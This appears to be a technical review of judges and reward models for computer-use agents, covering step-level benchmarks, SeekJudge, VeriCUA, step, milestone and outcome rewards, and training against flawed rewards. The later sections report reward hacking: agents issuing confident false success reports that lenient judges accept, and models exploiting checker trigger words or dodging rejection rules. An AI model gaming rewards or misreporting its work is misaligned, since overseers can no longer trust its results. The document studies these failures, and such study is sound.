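About 500 of the 5,634 steps in CUAStepBench are errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right 91% of the time without finding a single error. SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* therefore treats errors as the positive class. Recall is the share of errors that the judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are errors. A judge that flagged every step would have an F1 of about 16%.

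| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| Shang and colleagues with Qwen3.6-27B | 30.9% | 57.0% | 40.1% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| OS-Themis, a milestone-based judge, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

The judge with the best F1 finds about 215 of the 500 errors and raises about 225 false alarms. Shang and colleagues' judge, from October 2026, finds about 285 errors but raises about 640 false alarms. Although the leaderboard accepts outside submissions, every entry still comes from the logs of Wan and colleagues' paper.

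Nobody has published a blind human score for these steps, so it is hard to say how far 45.7% is from human performance. If two annotators each mark 9 errors per 100 steps but have only 4 in common, they agree on 90% of all steps, yet their F1 against each other is 44%. If real annotators disagree that much, the best judge is already near the highest score that the labels allow.

Scores are higher on the 346 key actions in *CUARewardBench*, of which 182 are good and 164 bad. In the Youtu-Agent Team's original tests of open models, the best single set-up judged 67.9% of them correctly. Shang and colleagues list 77.7% for GPT-5 and 81.2% for their own judge, a difference of about 12 correctly judged actions.

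The same judge can score 81% on one benchmark and 40% on the other, mainly because errors are rare in ordinary runs. It approves 88.5% of good key actions and flags 73.2% of bad ones. Among 1,000 ordinary steps with 90 errors, those rates would produce 66 correct flags and 105 false alarms, for an F1 of about 50%. The labelling rules also differ, since CUAStepBench counts a repaired mistake as correct.

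Steps are also harder to judge than outcomes, for models as for human annotators, because the final screen is often enough to judge an outcome, while labeling a step requires tracing a bad result back to its cause. If cell B12 shows the wrong total, the agent may have typed the wrong range, or it may have changed one of the amounts ten steps earlier.

Showing the judge more of the run doesn't necessarily make it better at telling good actions from bad ones. One prompt in *CUARewardBench* stops at the step being judged, while another includes the whole run and asks for more checks. GPT-5 approved 92% of the good actions and 38% of the bad ones with the first prompt, and 65% and 14% with the second. It became stricter, but J, the difference between the two approval rates, hardly changed (0.54 and 0.51).

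Shang and colleagues give the judge an intermediate amount of context. Their system uses the agent's stated intentions to divide a finished run into groups of steps with a shared subgoal. A model scores each action from 0 to 1, looking at the later actions in the group, then scores the group for its contribution to the task. The final score is

r = r_action × (0.1 + 0.9 × r_group)

Suppose the spreadsheet agent types the short range and saves. The save might score 1 as an action, but if the group "enter the total and save" scores 0.2, the combined score is 0.28, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the judge marks the save as bad. It would also mark the harmless click on B12 as bad if that click belonged to the same group. This effect of group scores on individual actions may explain some of the false alarms on CUAStepBench.

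The grouping still helps overall. Accuracy on the key actions was 81.2% with subgoal groups, 75.4% with the whole run as one group and 73.4% with fixed windows of five screenshots. Without the group scores, the judge approved more of the good actions but caught only 54.9% of the bad ones.

### Why more judges add little

Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the three best judges beat the best one by only about a point. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but the judges tend to fail on the same hard runs. Using models from different companies barely helps, because judges from different model families agree almost as much as judges from the same family (a kappa of 0.71 versus 0.73).

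At least one of the pooled judges was right on 99% of the runs, but a pool that contains both very lenient and very strict judges will nearly always include the right answer. Qwen3-VL-30B accepts nearly every success and GPT-5.2 catches 92% of the failures, so one or the other would be right on at least 95% of the runs. When the judges disagree, it is difficult to know which one is right.

Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. It improved the small Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6 by only 0.4.

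### Abstaining when judges disagree

Disagreement is more useful as a warning. The Youtu-Agent Team has three judges assess each item and keeps the verdict only if all three agree. Otherwise the system abstains. The three are Qwen2.5-VL-32B with one prompt and GLM-4.5V with two, chosen so that stricter and more lenient prompts check each other. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Whole runs | Key actions |
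|---|---|---|
| Items decided | 178 of 272 (65%) | 156 of 346 (45%) |
| Precision | 89.8% | 81.7% |
| NPV | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Successes or good actions accepted | 79 of 139 | 89 of 182 |
| Failures or bad actions caught | 84 of 133 | 40 of 164 |

For whole runs, leaving some undecided is a reasonable trade for fewer mistakes. GLM-4.5V alone, with its better prompt, made 49 mistakes on the 272 runs, while the three judges together made about 15 and left 94 runs undecided. The trade is much worse for steps, because the system catches only a quarter of the bad actions.

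The remaining data is also easier than the original, since judges disagree most on difficult cases. The team acknowledges that abstention might discard the most valuable training examples, and it hasn't tried the method in reinforcement learning. Even with abstention, a low success rate still lowers precision. If an agent succeeded on 20% of its tasks, the same error rates would reduce precision on whole runs from 90% to about 68%.

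### Finding the evidence before reading it

SeekJudge is an attempt to improve the judgment itself. Wan and colleagues argue that to judge a run, a judge must find the decisive screenshot and read the relevant detail in it, and that judges do both badly when they receive many images at once.

Wan and colleagues tested how extra screenshots affect a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B, using 123 runs that a single screenshot could settle. The judge always received that screenshot, along with others from the same run. With the extra screenshots, it accepted more failed runs, which lowered its precision, and F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Adding meaningless images of the same size caused no such drop, so the competing content was responsible rather than the length of the input. They tested only this small model, and stronger ones may cope better.

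SeekJudge divides the work among four roles:

1. One model call per step compares the screens before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
2. Another identifies what the agent clicked, turning raw coordinates into, for example, "cell B12".
3. A "seek" agent reads the resulting timeline. If the text isn't enough for a verdict, it picks one screenshot and asks a specific question about it.
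4. An "analyze" agent sees only that question and that screenshot, and returns the answer as text.

The last two roles can repeat for up to eight rounds, after which the seek agent judges the run and every step. In the spreadsheet task, the timeline might show that the agent summed B2 to B10. The seek agent could then ask which row contains the last amount, and the answer, row 11, would reveal the mistake.

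Removing this question-and-answer loop lowered F1 from 74.9% to 72.6% for whole runs and from 45.7% to 38.7% for steps, so close inspection matters more for step labels. The design depends on its text summaries, since a seek agent is unlikely to ask about anything the timeline leaves out or gets wrong. It also remains lenient about outcomes. The version with the best step score accepted about 74 of the 133 failed runs in CUAStepBench, although Wan and colleagues had deliberately kept runs on which SeekJudge's verdict was uncertain.

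In the newer *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge goes beyond the screenshots and inspects the machine itself, including its files and databases, after the agent has finished. It first lists what the task requires, then looks for evidence on each point. It can use the agent's own claims to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. It can confirm a requirement from one reading of stored data, but needs two separate checks that agree to refute it. If the evidence is inconclusive, it abstains. For the spreadsheet task, it could open the saved file and compare B12 with the ten amounts.

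On OSWorld, this judge gave a verdict on 78% of runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts matched the official scripts. An ordinary judge using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a verdict on every run and matched the scripts on 73.4%. Across three test environments, the new judge rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. Like the new judge, the scripts read the state of the machine, so both could miss some of the same errors.

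*VeriCUA* (2026) describes an unrelated judge with the same name that treats uncertainty differently. It is trained to decide when to probe the machine and is rewarded least for ending without a verdict. That should produce more labels, but it also discourages the judge from reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

The gains are smaller on old recordings, where the judge can no longer inspect the machine. On OSReward's hard subset, Sun, Yu and colleagues reached 70.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was 3.4 points above the best of the 27 single-pass judges. Much of the improvement with Flash came from stricter judging. Its mean of recall and specificity rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%, while Pro's rose from 61.6% to 69.2%. On the full set, the Flash version scored 87.2%, almost the same as the model's single-pass score of 87.0% in the original OSReward test. On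 23% of recorded WebArena runs, the judge's search was inconclusive, so it used the verdict it had formed before searching.

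## Does feedback on every step train a better agent than a verdict on the whole run?

Step labels carry more information about a run than a single verdict does, but judges make more mistakes when assigning them. Experiments on phone agents have had mixed results. An agent trained with GUI-Shepherd's step rewards completed about four more AndroidWorld tasks than one trained with outcome rewards, but when Zheng and colleagues tested step rewards on a model of the same size, it completed about four fewer.

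These comparisons are hard to interpret because they often change several things at once. A developer who switches from verdicts to step scores usually also changes the judge, and may start training on failed runs that the old method discarded. A better judge or more data could raise the success rate even if scoring every step added nothing.

### The precedent in mathematics

Researchers first studied this question in mathematics, where a step is a line of written reasoning and the verdict is whether the final answer is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version imitated solutions written by people and got 22.3% of answers wrong. Another imitated only those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, which is filtered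 behaviour cloning with a script checking the answers. It got 23.5% wrong, but needed only the final answer to each problem instead of a full written solution.

The two versions differed more in their reasoning. When the first version answered correctly, its reasoning contained a mistake 11.4% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the second. In one case, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

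Uesato and colleagues also compared two kinds of reward model. One learned from 9,856 step labels, which came from people marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The other learned only from whether the final answer was right. After reinforcement learning, when answers were chosen from 96 attempts at each problem, the model trained with step labels got 12.9% wrong and the model trained with answer checks got 12.7% wrong, a difference of about three problems out of 1,319. With one attempt, as an agent would usually have, the error rates were 34.4% with step labels and 31.2% with answer checks. Answer checks were also far more plentiful, because a script can check any number of answers for free.

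The reward model trained on answers had largely learned to judge steps anyway. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats the type of reward model and the type of label as separate choices, so a process reward model doesn't necessarily need step labels.

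Lightman and colleagues, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of harder problems. They trained reward models on the same solutions and changed only the labels, using a large reward model in place of human annotators. Labelling every step worked best at every dataset size. When each solution got only one label, labels from the large model worked better than labels from an answer check, which also accepts wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The number of labels per solution and their quality therefore each made a difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such methods, estimates the gain from step labels at about 8% and notes how much labour they took.

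This result comes from using the reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions. It doesn't show that a model trained on step rewards would write better solutions. Uesato and colleagues had tested that and found almost no difference in final answers.

Later work removed most of the human labelling. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, that produce step labels by Monte Carlo estimation. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's score.

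### Why computer use is different

Monte Carlo estimation is much harder to apply to a computer-use agent. It requires repeatedly restoring the machine to the same state, which is possible in a virtual machine but not on a live website or after the agent has sent an email. Scoring every step of a 300-step run with ten completions each, at an average of 150 remaining steps, would also take about 450,000 actions.

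The steps are also harder to judge. A line of algebra is usually right or wrong as written, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from what happens afterward. Many routes lead to the same result, so a judge has to recognize good actions that no reference run contains. Some mistakes are harmless because the agent can overwrite them, while others, such as placing an order, can't be undone. A judge that treats them alike will penalize the harmless mistakes too much and the irreversible ones too little.

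However, a verdict on the whole run may miss more mistakes in computer use than in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out that wrong reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. They expect this link to be weaker in other domains. For example, an agent editing a spreadsheet can put the right total in cell B12 but delete a column of notes along the way, and a script that checks only B12 would still reward the run.

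### Grading actions without executing them

In PRO-CUA, He and colleagues train web agents in ten rounds, each with two stages:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with at most 20 steps per task. The system stores every screen it reaches, together with the instruction and the earlier steps.
2. The browser is no longer needed. For each stored screen, the agent proposes several new actions, a process reward model grades each one 0 or 1, and GRPO makes the approved actions more probable than the rejected ones.

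The agent never executes the actions from the second stage, so the judge has to predict their effects from the screen. It is instructed to reject an action if a strictly better one exists. The reward also ignores everything that happens later in the run. If the judge approves the short range in the spreadsheet task, no later failure corrects that approval.

He and colleagues compare PRO-CUA with two methods that train only on successful runs. One is filtered behaviour cloning. The other, like PRO-CUA, uses GRPO on single steps, but a rule scores each proposed action by comparing it with the one in the successful run. An action gets 0.1 for being readable and another 0.9 if it has the right type, lands on the right element and matches the text with a word-level F1 above 0.5. If the successful run types "cheap flights to Denver", an agent that types "cheap flights to Boston" gets the full 1.0,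 because three of the four words match. An agent that instead clicks a link to the same Denver results gets only 0.1, because a click is the wrong type of action.

The table shows success rates on three web benchmarks, in percent:

| Base model | Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| | Filtered behaviour cloning | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
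| | Rule-based step rewards | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| | PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| | Filtered behaviour cloning | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| | Rule-based step rewards | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| | PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA leads by a wide margin on WebVoyager, whose tasks most resemble the training tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a test of 72 tasks, so PRO-CUA's leads over rule-based rewards are about five tasks for the smaller model and four for the larger. On Online-Mind2Web, the rule-based method did slightly better than PRO-CUA with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one.

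Both step-level methods beat filtered behaviour cloning on WebVoyager, but this doesn't show that step feedback is better than a verdict, because GRPO also learns from rejected actions. A fair test would include an agent trained by reinforcement learning on whole-run verdicts. He and colleagues left that method out because they consider it too slow and memory-intensive for live websites.

They ran one test that isolates the effect of the judge. On WebVoyager, they trained the 4-billion-parameter agent three times on the same screens, all from successful runs, and changed only the source of the step rewards. The agent scored 34.7% with the rule, 36.6% with a judge based on Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.8% with one based on GPT-5-mini. The full method, which also trains on screens from failed runs, reached 42.4%. Only about 2 points of its 7.7-point lead over the rule came from the judge, and the other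 5.7 or so came with the failed runs.

That larger share still has two possible explanations. Failed runs may contain more useful screens, because they include the situations in which the agent needs help. They also add data, which means more updates in each round. If the training tasks are about as hard as WebVoyager, the untrained agent succeeds on about 70 of its 256 attempts, so the other methods start with little to learn from. Training on an equal number of screens from each source would separate the two explanations, but He and colleagues don't report such a run. To avoid large numbers of near-identical screens, they also keep only runs in which the agent finished and gave an answer, which leaves out many of the screens on which it was stuck.

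Step judging did make this extra data usable, because the rule can't grade screens that only failed runs reached. The judge's overall strictness made little difference. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, yet the agents trained with them were almost equally good. GRPO compares actions proposed for the same screen, so a judge that is generally strict or lenient can still rank them correctly.

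GPT-5 graded the runs behind all of these success rates. Random grading errors would shrink the measured gaps between agents. A bigger concern is that the model that approved the agent's actions during training may share blind spots with GPT-5. The two training judges matched closely, which is somewhat reassuring because only one of them comes from the same company as GPT-5.

### Adding step scores to the run's reward

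Wan and colleagues kept reinforcement learning on whole runs and used step labels to refine the reward. SeekJudge gives each run a score S for how well it did, and each step k a score sₖ between −0.15 and +0.15 according to its class. The reward for a run of n steps is

R = S + (2/n) Σₖ sₖ

The second term is twice the average step score, so it can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.3. In the spreadsheet example, the average step score is 0.075 for a flawless run and 0.03 for the run with the repaired mistake. With the same S, the flawless run therefore gets 0.09 more reward, whereas a plain verdict would score the two runs the same. Because the step scores are averaged rather than summed, an agent can't increase its reward just by taking more steps.

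Every step in a run still receives the same advantage, so the step labels help rank runs but don't give good steps more credit than bad ones.

Wan and colleagues trained agents on three parts of OSWorld: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Impress, they tried several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Test success |
|---|---|
| Script, pass or fail | 30.4% |
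| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score for the run | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step term to the graded score raised success by 5.2 points, but the gain over SeekJudge's own pass-or-fail verdict was only 2.9 points. Wan and colleagues repeated three of their training runs to estimate the noise and found a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which makes the 5.2-point gain 1.8 standard errors and the 2.9-point gain only about one. The noise estimate is rough because it comes from three pairs of runs.

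In the first two rows, the agent gets one yes-or-no verdict per run, but replacing the script with SeekJudge raised success by 5.5 points, as much as the step term added. Across both base models and all three parts of OSWorld, the full SeekJudge reward beat the scripts by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.15. This is the best-supported result in the study, but it doesn't isolate the value of step labels because the full reward uses a different judge as well as finer feedback.

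Wan and colleagues also tested a version that does direct credit to single steps. Each step receives the run's reward plus twice its own score, and GRPO compares all the steps in the group. In the spreadsheet run, typing the short range would earn 0.1 less than a neutral step and typing the full range 0.3 more. The table shows how test success changed, in percentage points, compared with using only the average:

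| Base model | Chrome | Impress | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

Success fell in four of the six settings, and the overall average change was −1.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. The two ten-point changes are much larger than we would expect from the noise estimate. Both come from the operating-system tasks, and the test included only 12 of those, so the true noise there is probably greater.

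Errors in the step labels may explain why this version didn't help. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge-9B flags a third of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flags are correct. Many of these errors cancel out when averaged over the run, but when each step has its own reward, every false alarm directly discourages a good action.

### Milestones

With ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues reward a phone agent's progress at a few points in a run instead of at every step. Once the agent has succeeded at a task, GPT-4o turns the successful run into a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If the agent later finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. During training, a small language model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts the milestone as reached if the two match closely.

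In a successful run, the reward includes a bonus only for steps that hit a milestone. In a failed run, every step earns k/K for progress, where k is the number of milestones reached and K the number on the list. Steps that hit a milestone earn up to 0.5 more. The system multiplies these amounts by a weight that starts at 0.3, then adds 1 if the run succeeded. A step in a failed run can therefore earn at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, while every step in a successful run earns at least 1 if its format is valid.

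That gap matters because the matching is crude. Suppose the milestones for the spreadsheet task are to open the file, enter a sum in B12 and save. An agent that types the short range could get credit for all three, since the description of its action would look right. Its steps would earn about a third as much as a successful agent's, so the outcome reward would still favour the correct formula. On 500 milestone-action pairs, the matching was right 81% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, which took 70 times as long.

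The table shows success rates for agents trained with each kind of reward. The step rewards are scores from GPT-4o.

| Base model | Test | Untrained | Outcome | Step | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
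| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |

Milestone rewards came first in every row. On AndroidWorld, they beat outcome rewards by about five tasks out of 116 with both models. Zheng and colleagues also tested three training algorithms in two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of shopping, and milestone rewards had the highest overall success rate in all six cases. Each gap may be small, but such a consistent order is unlikely to be due to chance.

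The size of the AndroidWorld gain is less certain. The starting weight of 0.3 also scored best on AndroidWorld when Zheng and colleagues compared several, so the 44.0% may be slightly too high. They stress the hardest tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter agent reached 19.0% with milestones, 14.3% with no training and 9.5% with outcome rewards. These percentages fit a group of 21 tasks, so the agents solved four, three and two. The breakdown by difficulty also implies only 42 successes for the outcome-trained agent, whereas its overall score implies 46.

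Much of the benefit seems to come from failed runs, as in PRO-CUA. Removing the progress share from failed runs hurt the agent more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tested. Adding the same share to successful runs also made the agent worse. They conclude that success is a sufficient signal and that extra reward for every step dilutes it.

Revising the milestones mattered less. When people wrote a fixed list for each task, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 52.2% across the two phone benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when GPT-4o kept updating the lists. The automatic method also works only on tasks the agent has solved at least once, so unlike a list written by a person, it doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails.

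### Rewards for groups of actions

Shang and colleagues object that milestones can leave good work without credit. An agent may take a valid route that differs from the listed one, and the actions between two milestones receive no reward of their own. Updating the list reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, because the list holds only one route at a time.

Their adaptive-group method follows the route that the agent took, because it forms its subgoal groups from the finished run. For training, Shang and colleagues keep the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome and add half of a second advantage based on the step scores:

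Âₜ = Â(outcome) + 0.5 × (rₜ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rₜ is the score of step t, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every run in the group. For example, a failed spreadsheet run might have an outcome advantage of −0.58, in a group whose step scores have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Opening the file scores 0.8, so it gets −0.58 + 0.5 = −0.08. Typing the wrong formula, with the short range, scores 0, so it gets −0.58 − 0.5 = −1.08. Training then discourages opening the file only slightly and typing the wrong formula strongly, whereas the outcome alone would discourage both equally.

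The test used UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 140 OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. These are average success rates over three evaluations of each trained agent:

| Training | All 140 tasks | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Outcome only | 30.4% | 51.4% | 6.2% |
| Outcome plus SeekJudge's step scores | 31.4% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
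| Outcome plus adaptive-group scores | 34.5% | 56.4% | 9.2% |

Unlike the PRO-CUA experiments, this is a direct comparison between outcome rewards with and without step feedback, and the agent with adaptive-group scores did best in every column. But the evidence is weak because each agent's score varied by five or six points between evaluations, which gives the 4.1-point gain over outcome-only training a standard error of about 4.4. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, since Shang and colleagues evaluated the same trained agent three times. They also report single-run scores, which show a 4.9-point gain, but those scores are about one standard deviation above the three-run averages for every method, so the averages are safer to use.

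The held-out tasks are ones the untrained agent failed to solve in 32 attempts, so any success on them is notable. Still, 9.2% and 6.2% of 65 tasks are only about six and four tasks.

### Separating density from judge quality

The adaptive-group experiments include a useful test on the Impress tasks. Shang and colleagues trained three agents with a score for every step and varied only how the judge grouped the actions. Each grouping's accuracy on *CUARewardBench* is known, so the results can be compared with the quality of the judge:

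| Grouping of actions | Judge accuracy | Agent success on Impress |
|---|---|---|
| No step scores, outcome only | – | 41.6% |
| Fixed windows of five screenshots | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Whole run as one group | 75.4% | 41.6% |
| Groups by subgoal | 81.2% | 43.3% |

All three agents with step scores received equally dense feedback. The agent with the least accurate judge did worse than the one with no step scores, and the agent with the next judge did equally well. Only the agent with the most accurate judge did better, by less than one task out of 47. These differences are within the noise, but they suggest that step feedback is worth adding only if the judge is accurate enough. That would help explain the poor results with SeekJudge's scores for single steps and with the GPT-4o scores that Zheng and colleagues tested.

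The opposite test keeps the judge's labels fixed and changes only whether the reward goes to each step or to the whole run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using language models that solve competition mathematics in text. A model judge marked which parts of a solution each step established, broke or repaired. One version of training used these marks to reward each step separately, and the other combined them into one reward for the whole solution. Rewarding single steps raised the average score from 56.9% to 58.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 79.1% to 79.5% for one with 4 billion.

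This is the cleanest evidence that rewarding individual steps can help by itself, but the effect is small and clear only for the smaller model. The models scored 57.5% and 79.2% before this training, so one reward per solution had not improved them. Very few steps received a negative reward, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of rewarding good steps and provides little evidence on whether step feedback teaches a model to avoid or repair mistakes.

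Chen, Zhang and colleagues also examined how much credit an agent should get for work done after an unrepaired mistake. In ALFWorld, the text-based simulation of household chores, the success rate was 94.3% when steps that depended on the mistake got reduced credit, 90.2% when they got full credit and 84.2% when they got none. A simpler reward that counted only the steps before the first error helped in ALFWorld, where each subgoal depends on the previous one. It hurt performance in a simulated web shop, where choosing the wrong size doesn't invalidate a correct choice of price. Many office tasks resemble the shop in this respect, which is another reason to avoid labels that stop at the first error.

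The shop experiments raise the possibility that step feedback speeds up learning more than it improves the final agent. The comparison agent's algorithm already credited individual steps without step labels, by comparing actions taken in the same situation according to how their runs turned out. The agent with additional step rewards led by five points after 150 training steps, but the comparison agent had caught up by training step 200. In a separate experiment with a larger model, the agent with step rewards still led by 1.5 points after both had trained for equally long. Even a temporary lead could be valuable for computer-use agents, because their runs take far longer than those in a text simulation.

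## What happens when an agent is trained against an imperfect reward?

A judge that is accurate on recorded runs may still be a poor source of rewards, because training changes how the agent behaves. An agent that earns rewards for a certain kind of failure will fail that way more often, so a judge that starts with few errors can end up making many. The damage depends mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern the agent can learn.

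### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, and its mistakes are random. The average reward is then 0.9 for a success and 0.2 for any kind of failure, so the agent can increase its average reward only by succeeding more often. The errors make each update noisier but average out over many updates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of this case, concludes that training still works if the judge accepts successes more often than failures.

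In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the rewards used to train a model to write code. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's scores stayed within one percentage point of those achieved with clean rewards, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

Now suppose that the judge wrongly accepts every failed run that ends with a confident report of success, and no others. If 20% of failed runs end that way at first, the judge's error rates start out the same as before. But the agent can now turn a failed run's reward from 0 to 1 by writing such a report. Training makes these reports more common, so the share of failed runs that the judge accepts climbs towards 100%.

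Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums of long decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, their models went from about 20% right answers to about 90%. They then planted different errors in the checker:

| Planted error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Accept 20% of wrong answers or reject 50% of right ones, at random | Slower learning, similar final level |
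| Reject right answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accept wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accept any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

Wrong rejections did less harm because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them and still do the task. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused language-detection errors.

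Rewarding wrong answers removes the incentive to improve. When the checker tolerated near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so nearly all attempts earned the same reward and the models had little to learn from. The collapse with "python" also happened because the models, besides inserting the word, began to write Python-like code and make up its output, which made their arithmetic worse. Rewarding "certainly" did less damage because the word came with ordinary, mostly correct reasoning.

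The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse.

Human labels can contain systematic errors too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that real-world noise is often systematic and that wrong annotations are a more persistent problem than faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix.

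### Mistakes that apply to many tasks

A systematic error does more harm when the same wrong behaviour earns a reward on many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect with a tiny model and 64 multiplication questions. Their checker always accepted exactly one wrong answer per question, and they varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the questions had the same wrong answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%. That 16.0% doesn't show a reliable increase over the starting level, because the figure ranged from 2% to 56% across ten training runs. But using the same wrong answer for every question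 gave worse results than using different ones at nearly every learning rate that Li and colleagues tried.

This happens because the same network answers every question. Rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the network more likely to give it on all of them, and rejecting it makes the network less likely to do so. If computer-use agents behave similarly, a judge that misreads one obscure dialog box will do limited harm, because training on other tasks will counteract the error. The harm will be greater if the judge accepts confident closing reports as true, because it will then make the same mistake on every task.

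This also affects which errors are worth fixing. In the multiplication experiments, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

### When does group comparison cancel a judge's bias?

He and colleagues argue that a judge's overall strictness matters little in PRO-CUA, because GRPO compares only actions proposed for the same screen. If a lenient judge gave every action an extra 0.1, the advantages would not change.

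But their judge can return only 0 or 1. A more lenient judge can't raise every score slightly, and instead turns some of the zeros into ones. Take four candidate actions on the screen before step 3 of the spreadsheet run. The table gives each action's score, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

| Candidate | Accurate judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Misranking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
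| Type the full range | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Click AutoSum | 1 (+1) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| Type the short range | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Close the file | 0 (−1) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1) |

All four judges encourage selecting the full range and discourage closing the file. The strict judge also discourages AutoSum, which would have worked, and the lenient judge encourages selecting the short range as much as the correct actions. If these errors affect different actions at random, they average out over many screens and leave the correct ranking of actions. But if the lenient judge always overlooks a missing row, training reinforces selecting the short range every time this group comes up.

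The misranking judge and the accurate judge each approve half of the actions, so their approval rates can't be used to tell them apart. The similar results that He and colleagues got with a strict and a lenient judge support their claim about strictness, but they don't show that training still works when the judge consistently prefers the wrong action.

A judge's errors also tend to occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that one judge's errors within a training group are substantially correlated, and that the correlation varies by problem category. Taking a vote among several judges doesn't remove this correlation, because it comes from how a single judge scores similar attempts.

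### Comparing the judge with a script during training

Wan and colleagues measured how far a judge and an independent check drift apart while a computer-use agent trains. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B agents for 75 steps with four different rewards, and OSWorld's scripts also scored every training run. The table gives pass rates in percentage points, averaged over Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks:

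| Reward used in training | Rise in reward's pass rate | Rise in script's pass rate | Reward minus script at start | Reward minus script at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld script | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
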